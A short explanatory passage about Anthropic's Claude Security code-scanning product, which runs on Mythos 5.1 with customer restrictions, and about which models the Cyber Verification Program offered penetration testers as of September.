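Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use it. Anthropic can offer the stronger model more widely here because the product restricts what customers can do with it.

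In September, the Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Opus 5.5, and Anthropic planned to open Mythos 5.1 to the program's members "in the near future". A penetration tester who wanted fewer restrictions had to use the older Opus 5.
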